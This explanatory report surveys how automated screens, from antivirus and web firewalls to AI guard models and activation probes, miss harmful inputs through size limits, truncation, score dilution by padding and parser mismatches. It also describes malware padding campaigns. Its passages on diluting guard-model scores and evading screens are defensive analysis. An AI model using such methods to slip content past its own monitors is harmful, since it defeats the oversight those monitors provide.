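# Padding and Preprocessing Gaps in Automated Screening: From Antivirus to Generative AI Inputs

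## How automated input screening works

An automated screen is a program that checks an input before another program, called its *target*, acts on it. Antivirus software checks a downloaded file before Windows runs it, a spam filter checks a message before it reaches the inbox, and a *guard model* checks a request before an AI chatbot answers it.

A guard model is a classifier, often a small language model, that sorts the inputs or outputs of a larger AI model into safe and unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on a family of open guard models, places the guard between the user and the main model. The guard receives the prompt and sends its verdict to the application, which determines whether the main model receives the prompt.

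### One input from arrival to decision

When a tenant pastes a forty-page lease into an AI assistant, *preprocessing* turns the string of characters into something a classifier can use. For text, that means splitting it into tokens, the short fragments (a word or part of one) that language models take as input. If the lease has more tokens than the screen accepts, the software can discard the excess, which is called *truncation*, cut the text into *windows* and score each separately, or refuse the input. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production guard for AI agents, lists these context-limit rejections among the figures that the guard's operators monitor.

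The next step is to score the input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic for the activation probe, a kind of screen that Google DeepMind uses. A probe is a very small classifier whose input is the target model's activations, the numbers that model already computes for each token. Token $j$ has an activation vector $x_j$, and the simplest probe multiplies it by a vector of learned weights $w$ to get a score for that token.

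A forty-page lease now has tens of thousands of scores, and the screen needs one. The *aggregation rule* supplies it. The simplest rule is the average over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

The screen converts $S$ to a value between 0 and 1 and compares it with a *threshold*. If the value is above the threshold, the operator's software intervenes; otherwise, the assistant answers the tenant.

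The rule for combining token scores can greatly affect what a screen flags. Suppose tokens are scored from 0 to 1, and a harmful passage has 50 tokens that score 0.9 each. Alone, the passage averages 0.9. If the same passage appears among 950 harmless tokens that score 0.1 each, the average falls to 0.14. This is called *dilution*. To avoid it, Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that keeps the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, points out that without any averaging, a single token with an unusually high score can cause a whole harmless exchange to be flagged.

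A screen can do more than allow or block an input. HaloGuard leaves the action to the application, which may allow the prompt, block it, log it, ask the user to clarify, or send it to a larger model or a human reviewer. Many screens therefore use two thresholds. They pass inputs that score below the lower one, block those that score above the upper one, and send the uncertain inputs in between to a slower but better check.

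A screening stage sometimes fails because the input is malformed or the analysis software crashes, but the system still has to return an answer. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice developers then face. They can label the failed inputs malicious and accept more false alarms, or label them benign and detect less malware.

### Reading a file and running it

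There are two ways to score a file. *Static analysis* examines a program without running it. *FDM* (2026), a guide to building malware detectors, lists the file's structure and metadata, the text strings inside it, and the system functions it calls as things to examine. *Dynamic analysis* runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records what it does.

Ponte and colleagues built a research pipeline, OBELISK, that combines static and dynamic analysis in the order they believe commercial products use. Vendors keep their designs secret, so this order is partly inferred. OBELISK first checks each file against a list of known signatures, which takes hundredths of a second. A static model then takes fractions of a second. Dynamic analysis often needs several seconds per file, so OBELISK reserves it for files on which the static model's result is inconclusive. With a single threshold,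 every file that looked benign would have to go on to the sandbox, and that time saving would be lost.

Dynamic analysis, which runs a program and watches what it does, often does worse than static analysis when each works alone, according to Ponte and colleagues, who treat it as a last line of defence. One reason is that malware often detects a fake environment and changes its behaviour, as MITRE D3FEND's public catalogue of defensive techniques warns in its entry *Dynamic Analysis*. Another is that a sandbox run shows only some of the many paths a program can take, and operators cut runs short to save time. The record of the run also needs preprocessing, and OBELISK's dynamic model, at the end of the pipeline, accepts at most 512 tokens of it.

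Static analysis is still used because it avoids all this. *Trident* (2026), a paper on combining language models with behavioural evidence, acknowledges that attackers can manipulate static features more easily, but says a major benefit of these features is that nobody has to run a dangerous file to get them.

### Recall and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a screen works. *Recall* is the share of harmful inputs it catches. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 30 malware detectors, therefore sets each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% where its design allows.

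One per cent sounds strict. Whether it is depends on how rare harm is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against deception, works through a hypothetical deployment with 100,000 interactions and a recall of 90%:

| Share of inputs that are harmful | False positive rate | Harmful inputs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
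| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

In the bottom row, more than 99 of every 100 flags are for harmless users. This is why AI companies work so hard to reduce flag rates by fractions of a per cent. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, a rate that Cunningham and colleagues treat as an obstacle to deployment. Their newer system flags 0.05%.

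Benchmark figures look much worse than these, but the two are not directly comparable. Averaged over seven public test sets, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. Such test sets include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, whereas most prompts in real traffic do not resemble harmful ones.

### Why a screen is smaller than its target

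A screen has to check every input, although nearly all are harmless. Kramár and colleagues note that checking each exchange with a model as capable as the target could double the cost of the service. On a personal computer, the hardware limits screening. For EXE-Bench, Ponte and colleagues assume an ordinary laptop without a graphics processor, and their speed score falls exponentially as the time per file grows.

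Screening also makes users wait. Persona Guardrail is designed to return a verdict within 100 milliseconds. In its load test on one accelerator, 90% of calls met that target throughout, but the slowest 1% missed it once traffic reached 30 requests a second. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a lighter design, in which a small model converts the prompt into a list of numbers and a conventional classifier scores the list. The two fastest versions need under 40 milliseconds of computation and keep recall above 94.7%.

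In Anthropic's two-stage screening system, the main model was Claude Opus 4 and the second-stage screen was a version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The first-stage screen was about a third of the size and cost of the second. All traffic went through the first stage, and roughly 10% continued to the second. If a second-stage check costs one unit, the first stage costs about 0.33 units per exchange and the second averages about 0.10. Cunningham and colleagues therefore attribute about 77% of the screening cost to the first stage, so reducing that cost requires shrinking the first-stage model.

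Small screens can be fast without losing much accuracy. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that scores within 1.7 points of the best model tested at recognising harmful prompts. The scores are F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The guard responds up to 16.6 times faster than guards built on full language models. A 27-billion-parameter guard in the same comparison did substantially worse than several small ones.

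Making a screen small and fast mainly limits how much input it can examine. A 100-millisecond time limit restricts the length of text it can process. An image classifier built for small pictures has to shrink large ones, which removes fine detail. A sandbox stops when its time runs out. The system being protected may have looser limits or none at all.

As of 2026, the large AI companies combine several screens. Google has deployed activation probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. In tests, Kramár and colleagues passed only the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the pair made fewer errors than either alone. Because a probe uses the target model's own activations, it starts from the same tokens, which leaves less room for the two to process an input differently. A probe can still aggregate signals across tokens badly, and probes trained on short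 prompts did poorly on long ones.

Anthropic's latest system likewise runs a probe first, then a probe and a separate classifier together. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a method that drew answers to all eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Kramár and colleagues are less optimistic about their own domain, and write that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

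### Three ways to miss harmful content

A screen can accurately judge everything it scores and still let harmful input through. Publicly documented failures fall into three kinds, each with an everyday equivalent that involves no harmful intent.

Automated screening misses harmful content that falls outside the portion it examines. Truncation cuts off part of a text or file before the classifier receives it, and a sandbox's time limit leaves later behaviour unobserved. A better classifier would not help, because the missing material never reaches it.

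A screen and its target can read the same characters and interpret them differently. Suppose a customer orders a cake for "04/05". The American clerk who screens orders finds April 5 free in the diary and approves the order. The British baker reads the date as 4 May, when the shop is shut. Any difference between what a screen reads and what its target processes is called a *preprocessing gap*. The term also covers content the screen never reads, such as page nine in the earlier example.

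*Outweighed content.* A restaurant with 39 five-star reviews and a single one-star review that reports food poisoning has an average of 4.9. The average correctly includes the bad review, but a diner who looks only at the average won't learn about the food poisoning.

It is useful to distinguish these problems because a remedy for one can leave another untouched or make it worse. More time lets the teacher reach page nine, but more reviews of the same restaurant only push the average higher. Flagging any restaurant with a report of food poisoning would deal with the outweighed review, but it wouldn't help with an essay whose last pages go unread. Neither extra time nor a different way of counting helps with the cake, because the clerk and the baker have to agree on how to write a date.

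### The additive adversary

All three failures can happen by accident, for example when a lease is unusually long. An attacker can also cause them by *padding*, which means adding content that leaves the harmful part working but changes what the screen reads or the score it gives. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who can only pad, called the *additive adversary*. Formally, this attacker can change a feature of the input from absent to present but cannot alter one that is already present.

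Attackers are assumed only to add content to a program, because changing an arbitrary byte of an executable file will most likely make it behave differently or fail to run. Adding is much safer, since the Windows program format allows sections that the program never uses. Fleshman and colleagues trace this assumption to work by Dalvi and others in 2004. Spammers who insert innocent words into their messages are an early case. A 2018 survey that Fleshman and colleagues cite found the assumption in nine of ten studies on evading detectors of malicious PDF files. They explain that attackers have no reason to try anything harder while adding content works.

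Why it works is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results. Features typical of malware have positive weights and features typical of ordinary software have negative ones. An attacker who adds enough of the latter pulls the total below the threshold while every sign of malware stays in place. (The networks in the paper's title forbid negative weights.)

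Fleshman and colleagues draw a comparison with an image file that contains extra pixels outside its cropping box. A person who opens the file sees only the cropped picture. A classifier that takes in the whole file also counts the hidden pixels, and enough of them can change its verdict even though the picture looks the same. Reading the whole file is therefore no protection in itself. The example involves two problems at once, since the classifier reads different content from what the viewer sees, and the hidden content can outweigh the visible content in the score.

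The model does not cover attackers who do more than add content. Malware authors often *pack* their programs, which disguises the whole file, and Fleshman and colleagues name dynamic analysis as the usual response. They also think malware is slightly easier to defend against than spam, because malware has to keep working as a program while a spammer can insert almost anything. A chatbot prompt is closer to spam, because its author can reword the request as well as surround it with other text.

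## Size limits and partial scanning in antivirus

The crudest form of padding makes a malicious file so large that the scanner skips it, so the attacker doesn't need to fool a classifier. Scanners have size limits for good reasons, though, and simply removing them creates a different weakness.

### Why scanners have limits

Scanning large files takes more time and memory. *SuperSize Me*, a study of inflated malware by the security company Trellix, explains that this can slow down the whole computer, so some antivirus engines skip files above a set size.

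Archives are a bigger problem because a small one can hold a very large amount of data. Compression shortens repeated data, and one zip archive that Trellix examined grew from about 1.1 MB to about 1.1 GB when unpacked. Archives can also be nested. If an archive holds ten archives, each of those holds ten more, and so on, the fifth level contains 100,000 files. If a scanner unpacked everything, an attacker could fill its disk with one email attachment.

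*clamd.conf*, the configuration manual for the open-source antivirus engine ClamAV, describes separate limits on file size, total data scanned per file, archive nesting depth, the number of files in a container and scan time. The total counts every layer, so a 1 MB archive containing one 1 MB file uses 2 MB. The manual warns that setting the time limit too high could let certain files lock up the scanner, causing a denial of service, and that lifting the size limits may cause "severe damage to the system".

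So without limits, one hostile file can stop the scanner for everyone, and with them, one hostile file can get past it.

### Reading only part of a file

Early scanners saved time by reading only a small part of each file. Lecture slides from the University of Virginia (2017) list "head/tail scanning", which reads only the beginning and end of a file, among the ways to speed up a scanner. A typical virus of the time attached its code to the beginning or end of an existing program and changed the program's first instructions so that the virus ran first. The two ends of the file therefore held most of what a scanner needed. Other scanners compared the bytes at the entry point, where a program starts running, with those of known viruses.

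Scanning only the beginning, end and entry point of a program relied on virus writers' habit of putting their code there. Such a scan can miss a virus that sits in the middle of a program and takes control only after the program has been running for a while. Junk added after a virus can also push it outside the section scanned at the end of the file. Machine learning systems later made the same compromise. MalConv, a neural network that scores a program's raw bytes, originally had a fixed maximum input length, and many guard models truncate long prompts.

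### What to do with an oversized input

Once an input exceeds a limit, the screen can respond in four ways.

| Response | Cost to users | Cost to security |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it unscanned | None at first | Anything large enough gets in, and the log looks the same as for a clean file |
| Scan part of it and pass the whole | A short delay | Harmful content outside the scanned part gets in |
| Pass it and report it as unscanned | Someone has to read the reports and act on them | The file may run before anyone does |
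| Block it | Legitimate large files don't arrive | Low for this file, but people may start sharing large files through channels with no screen |

The administrator who configures an antivirus scanner usually decides how to treat files it cannot fully scan. ClamAV does not scan files above its size limit, and it scans an archive's contents only until it reaches the limit on total data. Its AlertExceedsMax setting, which is off by default, flags files that exceed the main limits under a name that begins "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded". An administrator who turns it on can also have the mail server block mail that triggers the alert. Administrators face the same choice with encrypted archives of any size, because the scanner cannot read their contents, and the alert for those is also off by default.

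Some limits apply to only one kind of analysis. For example, the engine doesn't search files above a certain size for embedded programs, but it still runs other checks on them. A large file reported as "scanned" may therefore have had fewer checks than a small one.

Web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website, face the same decision. ModSecurity (2026), an explanation of the size limits in an open-source firewall, describes two settings for requests that are too large. "Reject", the default, ends the connection, while "ProcessPartial" inspects the request up to the limit and ignores the rest. In a demonstration with three small files, a rule that looks for the word "attack" fires when the file containing that word comes first, but not when it comes last, beyond the limit.

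The second setting exists because administrators often run a new firewall in a detection-only mode, in which it logs suspicious requests without interfering. Rejecting every oversized request would be interference. ModSecurity's documentation calls partial inspection "not ideal" because of possible evasion, but acceptable in some circumstances. A trial period is one of them, since it lets an administrator find out how many legitimate requests a strict limit would stop.

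Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets users of its firewall choose what a rule does when the part of a request it inspects exceeds the size limit. The rule can inspect the portion that fits, treat the request as a match without inspecting it, or treat it as a non-match. A match blocks the request only if the rule is set to block. If the firewall lets the request through, the website receives all of it, including any part the firewall didn't inspect. AWS suggests writing explicit exceptions for the large requests a site needs and blocking all others, though the exempted requests still go partly uninspected.

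AWS warns that one of its own rules for blocking requests by size might stop legitimate ones. United Security Providers' *Handling large request and response payloads with OWASP CRS attack detection*, a firewall vendor's guide, explains that very high limits also cause problems, because they use a lot of memory and processor time and make denial of service more likely.

The simplest arrangement is for the receiving system to reject any file larger than the scanner can read. ClamAV recommends something similar for email, advising administrators to match the limit on data sent to the scanner to the mail server's attachment limit. Compression weakens this protection because an attachment can be well under both limits when it arrives but hundreds of times larger when the recipient opens it.

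### Binary padding in MITRE ATT&CK

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its entry on binary padding, T1027.001, is *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), last updated on 4 November 2026. According to the entry, a padded file may be too large for a security tool to handle. It is also less likely to reach analysts, because public scanning services limit upload sizes.

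The entry lists 31 hacking groups and pieces of malicious software, and the oldest report it cites dates from 2014. Comnie added 64 MB of garbage to a file. Grandoreiro, a banking trojan, included images that made each program at least 300 MB. The list shows that padding is common and has been used for years. It is weaker evidence that padding works, because it doesn't record whether the padding helped malware avoid detection, and in several cases the attacker's purpose is an analyst's guess.

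Padded programs still run because Windows loads only the sections listed in a program's header and ignores whatever follows them, as Mertens explains in *Size Matters for Many Security Controls*. This creates a preprocessing gap, since the scanner has to handle a gigabyte while the computer runs a program of ordinary size. In October 2023, Mertens found a 1 GB example delivered through a link in an email. Only 3 of 54 scanners on a public service flagged the compressed archive that contained it. Size may explain some of the misses, but scanners can also miss a sample because it is new or unusual.

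### Why padding changes a file's hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. Security teams use hashes to share lists of known malware. A scanner computes a file's hash and looks it up in the list, which is much faster than analysing the file.

An exact-match list can only recognise exact copies. According to ATT&CK's entry, the group Patchwork apparently added four random letters to its malware to change the hash. Even if all four are lower-case, there are $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possible versions, each with its own hash that a defender would have to list separately. Four bytes have no noticeable effect on file size, so raising a scanner's size limit would not help.

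Lists of approved files don't have this weakness. Adding bytes to malware can stop it from matching a list of known threats, but the altered file still won't match any approved program. The drawback is that users can't run a new or updated program until someone approves it.

MITRE says that padding can also help malware avoid static antivirus signatures, which are patterns that a scanner looks for inside a file. Appended junk will break a signature that relies on the file's total size or on bytes at a set distance from the end, but one that matches a distinctive string anywhere in the file still works, provided the scanner reads far enough to reach the string.

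### Emotet in March 2023

Emotet began as a banking trojan in 2014 and grew into a large network of infected computers that spread it by email. It resumed sending email on 7 March 2023 after more than three months of inactivity, according to Cofense (2023), an email security company. The messages looked like replies in existing conversations. Each had an attached zip archive that a mail scanner could open because it had no password.

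The archives contained Word documents of about 500 MB, but Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found that some of the archives were only about 646 KB. If the recipient enabled macros, small programs inside a document, the document downloaded a second file containing Emotet itself. The attackers had inflated this file too. Trend Micro, a security company, describes one that grew from 616 KB to 548.1 MB. The padding in both the document and the second file consisted of zero bytes, which compress to almost nothing.

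The structure of a Word document of this type shows how much of it is padding. The file begins with a header, followed by blocks of 512 bytes, and contains a table that records where its data is. In one inflated document that Trellix took apart, the table had four sections of 128 entries each, enough for 512 blocks. With the header, which takes up one more block, the usable part of the document could be at most

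$$(4 \times 128 + 1) \times 512 = 262{,}656 \text{ bytes.}$$

The file was 538,142,720 bytes, but all the data Word could use fit in 0.05% of it. A scanner could have worked this out from the header without reading the rest.

The documents also contained passages from *Moby-Dick*, probably to make scanners score them as harmless. *Emotet Again! The First Malspam Wave of 2023*, a 10 March 2023 analysis by the security company Deep Instinct, found the passages in white text on white pages and points out that many tools classify a document with only an image and a macro as malicious. Talos regards the passages as another way to increase the file size, but the whole document had only 14,801 characters, a negligible addition to 500 MB. If the passages were meant to influence the score, the attackers prepared both for scanners that would skip the file and for scanners that would read it and let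 harmless content outweigh the macro.

Deep Instinct reported that many security products and sandboxes don't scan files this large, which also interrupts the automated analysis that defenders use to learn about new malware. How many infections resulted is unclear. On 16 March, nine days after the campaign began, the operators switched to OneNote documents. Talos believes that they change their methods according to how many computers they infect, so the inflated documents may have performed badly. If they did, the cause could have been the macros rather than the padding, because Microsoft had recently restricted macros and other groups had already moved to OneNote for that reason.

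Defenders used methods that did not require scanning all 500 MB. Trend Micro's *EMOTET Returns With New Spam Campaign* (2023) lists a spam-blocking rule, dated 15 March, that targets the email instead of the document. The company also advised users to keep macros disabled. Deep Instinct noted that Emotet's loader seemed to behave as it had before, so products that also monitor what a program does had a better chance of stopping it.

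### Padding in 2026

Three years later, attackers were still using the same trick. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, investigated a campaign from April 2026 that spread Vidar, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Victims thought they were downloading pirated software. The largest file was 491 MB, of which 2.3 MB was real content. According to Unit 42, most automated sandboxes silently skip files of that size. An analyst who sees no alert may assume that the sandbox ran the program and found nothing.

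The Vidar campaign also evaded hash lists. Its operators used a service that builds a new version of the program on request, and Unit 42 counted 27 distinct builds among the first 43 samples.

Krejsa's *GoFlateLoader* describes another program that relied on size for nearly all its protection, a simple loader that installs several kinds of password-stealing software. Its files are typically 700 to 950 MB, and it has none of the usual tricks for detecting a sandbox or a debugger. Krejsa suspects that its developers chose the size to exceed the upload limit of a public scanning service. Krejsa's employer, the security company Gen, protected more than 33,000 users from the loader after the beginning of April 2026. That number is evidence of how widely the loader circulated, but it also means that the padding failed against at least one company's products.

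Both campaigns used password-protected archives, which prevent a mail or web scanner from inspecting the oversized file. The victim enters the password and unpacks the archive on their own computer.

### Removing the padding

MITRE says that binary padding "cannot be easily mitigated with preventive controls". That seems too pessimistic for padding made of identical bytes. Unit 42 recommends removing null bytes before applying a size limit, and notes that its 491 MB sample compresses to about 2.4 MB. Applying the limit to what remains would protect the scanner from overload without exempting the file.

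Analysts already remove padding by hand. In *Quick Tip For Artificially Inflated PE Files*, Stevens examined a program with 953 MB of appended data, confirmed that every byte had the same value, and removed the data so that the usual tools could process the program. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Azul Plugin Debloat* removes padding as part of a larger analysis system.

Random padding is harder to remove. An open-source tool on PyPI, the public index of Python software, shrinks inflated programs but offers only partial support when the junk is too random. Random bytes also compress poorly, so the attacker has to send a large archive, which some now do. *Five layers deep* (2026), a Rogue Authority blog post of 30 November, describes a fake advertising contract in a 126 MB zip archive. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the analysis and wrote it up. One file in the archive contained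 101 MB of random bytes, which put even the compressed archive above the upload limits of some sandboxes and scanners.

A scanner can't simply discard everything after the last section of a program, because some of it may matter. Trellix notes that legitimate programs often keep their digital certificates there. Malware uses the space too. According to ATT&CK, LightSpy stores its configuration at the end of its file. Removing a long run of zeros is fairly safe, but removing 100 MB of apparently random data could discard an encrypted part of the malware.

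Defenders can also treat a mismatch between a file's size and its legitimate content as suspicious. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Obfuscated Files or Information* (2025) looks for a large file with little legitimate content, followed by a new process or by movement to other computers on the network. Each organisation sets its own size threshold. The strategy can catch a file that the scanner skipped, but the alert may come only after the program has started to run.

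## Scanners that read a file differently from the program that opens it

A scanner needs a *parser*, the code that works out where each part of a file begins and what kind of content it holds. Scanners usually have their own parsers, separate from those in the programs that will open the file. If the two parsers interpret a file differently, the scanner may check content that the program ignores and miss content that the program uses. This can happen with a file of any size, even when the scanner reads every byte.

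### Two readers of one message

Some of the earliest work on this problem concerned network traffic. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, examined intrusion detection systems, which copy network traffic and search it for signs of attack. Computers send data in numbered packets that may arrive out of order, and the receiving computer reassembles them. The detection system has to reassemble its own copy and predict what the receiver will do with each packet.

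Suppose a landlord asks the porter to report any message to a tenant that contains the word CAT. A sender writes one letter on each of four numbered cards, C, H, A and T, and leaves the stamp off the H. The porter copies every card, reads CHAT and reports nothing, but the tenant throws away unstamped mail and reads CAT. Ptacek and Newsham call this technique *insertion* because the sender adds something to the monitor's copy that the recipient never uses.

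The landlord could tell the porter to ignore unstamped cards too, but the tenant next door keeps them. Someone could then send that tenant the cards C, A and T, with no stamp on the A. The porter would ignore the A and read CT, while the tenant would read CAT. This is *evasion*, in which the monitor misses something the recipient accepts. Making the monitor stricter therefore replaces one error with the other unless its rule matches each recipient's.

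Some mismatches are ordinary bugs. For example, packets carry a checksum, a number that shows whether the data was damaged on the way, and most computers discard a packet if its checksum is wrong. A monitor that doesn't verify checksums will read packets that those computers discard, but its developers can fix this by adding the check.

Other mismatches are harder to fix. When two pieces of a message overlap but contain different data, the receiver must choose which data to keep. In 1998, Windows NT always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux sometimes preferred the newer data. The pieces don't show which operating system the receiver runs. Ptacek and Newsham call a case *ambiguous* if the monitor needs a second source of information to resolve it. Even a list of every computer's operating system wouldn't resolve every case, since a computer that has run out of memory drops packets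 it would normally accept.

Researchers tested four of the most popular intrusion detection systems of the time, and all four recognised a test attack sent normally. The researchers then split the packets into smaller fragments, as networks sometimes do with large packets. None of the four recognised the attack, even when the fragments arrived in order. One product also had a replay feature for administrators that followed looser rules than its detector, so a person checking an alert could see a different conversation from the one the software had analysed.

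Those versions are long obsolete, but inspection devices still differ. *Fingerprinting Deep Packet Inspection Devices by Their Ambiguities* (2025) bases its method of identifying them on the classic evasion attacks, because those attacks exploit the ways real devices differ.

### Wrong type and wrong structure

Antivirus software has the same problem with files. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, Jana and Shmatikov (2012) took five simple viruses and altered only the descriptive data in the infected files, leaving the viruses untouched. An alteration succeeded if a scanner that caught the original file missed the altered one and at least one real program could still open or run it. They used VirusTotal, a public service that checks files with many scanners, and reported results for the 36 scanners that were available throughout. They found 45 exploits of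 two kinds, and all 36 scanners were vulnerable to both.

In what Jana and Shmatikov call a *chameleon* attack, the scanner misidentifies the file's type. It uses the type to decide how to parse the file and which virus signatures to look for, so if it gets the type wrong, it may never check for the right ones. Renaming a file isn't enough to cause this, because scanners don't rely on the name alone.

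In a *werewolf* attack, the scanner and the target program parse the file differently. The scanner may then scan the wrong part of the file, or treat the file as damaged and skip some of its checks.

Some of the 45 exploits fooled only one of the 36 scanners, while one fooled 35. Checking each file with several scanners therefore helps against many discrepancies but not all. Keeping the choice of scanner secret is also weak protection, because three of the exploits got past Gmail's scanner at the time even though the researchers didn't know which product it was.

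VirusTotal runs command-line versions of the scanners, which don't watch what happens when a file is opened. The results therefore apply more to a scanner on a mail server than to a full security product on a personal computer. Jana and Shmatikov did confirm the attacks against the desktop versions available to them.

### Recent measurements

*WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested five web application firewalls in front of small websites built with popular software. Each of the 373,670 requests contained a simple attack that the firewalls blocked in its normal form. An automated tool altered only the material around the attack. The study found 1,207 unique bypasses. The abstract reports bypasses for all five firewalls, but the detailed results show none for the AWS firewall.

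A bypass counted only if the website recovered the attack intact. Most firewalls let through requests they cannot parse, but websites often reject those requests. If getting past the firewall had been enough, more than half of the altered requests could have counted. The total of 1,207 bypasses still exaggerates the number of separate flaws, because it counts each pairing of a firewall with a website framework, and all the bypasses fall into 24 classes. The tests also used default settings, and Microsoft was already replacing its firewall's rules.

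CERT/CC's *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026) shows why it matters whether the target can read the input. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, had warned on 9 March that scanners might misread certain malformed zip archives. Further tests showed that standard unzipping tools couldn't extract the contents either, so a victim would need special software to reach the malware. CERT/CC decided this was not a vulnerability, though it advised antivirus vendors to consider alerting users to such files.

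Zip parsers can interpret the same file differently. You, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My ZIP isn't your ZIP*, compared 50 parsers in 19 programming languages and found that almost all of the 1,225 possible pairs could disagree about at least one file. They sorted the differences into 14 types and showed that some could get an attachment past an email gateway. They attribute the risk to an imprecise specification. The problem also affects office documents and Android apps, which use the zip format internally.

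Parsers from the same organisation can also disagree. People often share AI models as pickle files, a Python format. Loading a pickle file can run code, so the model-sharing platform Hugging Face scans these files for malicious content. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) compared the three pickle parsers that come with Python. Its automated tool found 14 discrepancies, each within ten minutes of starting a run, and four of them could get a malicious file past scanners. A researcher who spent about 60 hours reading the code also found 14, but only 10 were the same, so each method missed four that the other found.

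The public scanners known to Applegate and Kellas all use Python's analysis parser, but Python loads files with other parsers. In all four serious cases, the analysis parser stopped with an error on a file that at least one of the loading parsers accepted. A scanner that blocked every file it failed to parse would have caught all four.

### Can a scanner copy every parser?

Jana and Shmatikov argue that a scanner protecting many computers can't feasibly solve this problem by parsing each file exactly as the target program does. It would need to know every program that might open the file, reproduce each one's bugs, and change whenever any of them was updated. Following the format's specification isn't enough, because programs also try to open damaged files, each in its own way. Developers have found exact imitation difficult even when compatibility was their main aim. Of 743 compatibility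 bugs between OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, 238 came from file processing.

Making the scanner more tolerant than any program doesn't solve the problem either. Many scanners ignore checksums inside archives, since they are built to find malware and not to verify that a file is undamaged. Jana and Shmatikov found that this still created differences that an attacker could use, even though a scanner that ignores checksums should accept every file that a stricter program accepts.

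However, a scanner doesn't need to imitate each program perfectly. It needs to examine everything that any of them might extract. Let $P_i(x)$ be the set of objects that program $i$ extracts from file $x$, and $V(x)$ the set that the scanner examines. For $n$ programs, the requirement is

$$P_1(x)\cup P_2(x)\cup\dots\cup P_n(x)\subseteq V(x).$$

The scanner can examine extra objects, though this takes more time and causes some false alarms. *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* (Chen, 2026) applies this principle to attachments. The mail server parses each message at least twice, once strictly by the standards and once as leniently as common mail programs do, then scans every attachment that either method finds. If the lenient method finds anything the strict one missed, the server should by default quarantine the message or restrict access to it, even when the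 scan finds nothing harmful.

This only partly answers the objection. The operator still needs a reasonable idea of which mail programs people use, and an unnoticed difference in parsing can still let an attachment through. Repeated parsing also gives attackers a way to overload the server, so Chen requires resource limits and requires that messages exceeding them be held back or rejected. The proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard, and it includes no figures on how much legitimate mail would be delayed.

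### Sharing a parser or changing the input

The scanner and the program can't disagree about how to parse a file if both use the output of the same parser. Jana and Shmatikov sketch a design in which the program's own parser sends its output to the scanner, and the rest of the program receives that output only after the scanner approves it. The parser must run with few privileges, because a malicious file could exploit a bug in it before the scanner has checked anything. Google's activation probes similarly use the target model's own representation of the input.

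For ordinary software, this design requires program developers and antivirus vendors to agree on an interface. In 2012, only some archiving programs had anything like one. Alternatively, the scanner and the program can use the same parsing library. ClamAV avoided two of the discrepancies this way, because its library for one compressed format had similar origins to the program that opens that format. The two copies must still be kept consistent when either is updated. A gateway has another problem, because the recipient's program takes a file as input and will parse it again.

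Gateways can *normalise* an input by rewriting it in one standard form and forwarding only the new version. (For a picture that a system shrinks before checking, the equivalent would be to give the target the shrunken copy.) Akhavani and colleagues built a normaliser for one kind of web form data. It parses each request by strict rules and builds a new one from only the necessary parts. Of 63 requests that had bypassed firewalls, it rejected 55 and rewrote 8, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all 8. The tool accepted valid examples from three software projects, but the researchers didn't measure how many legitimate requests it would reject in real traffic.

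Normalising files is harder, because the normaliser has to parse a file before it can rewrite it and may make the same mistakes as a scanner. Jana and Shmatikov consider normalisation infeasible for all but the simplest formats. Chen warns that speculative repairs to an email can change its structure or the meaning of its attachments.

Most of the normaliser's success came from refusing requests, which raises the question of whether a screen could reject anything irregular. This is more practical for web requests than for files, since published standards define a valid request. Akhavani and colleagues argue that the lack of bypasses against AWS's firewall supports strict adherence to those standards, though they acknowledge that vendors must also accommodate their customers' existing systems. For files, Jana and Shmatikov cite a finding that up to 68% of Windows executables have structural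 anomalies, so a gateway that accepted only perfect files could reject most programs. Chen proposes that the server refuse a message only if its faults leave no single safe interpretation, and give other irregular messages the extra scan. Operators would log irregular messages at first and start blocking them later.

### Scanning when the user opens the file

A scanner on the user's own computer can wait until someone opens a file. This works well for archives, because the unzipping program has by then extracted the contents as ordinary files, which the scanner can check without parsing the archive.

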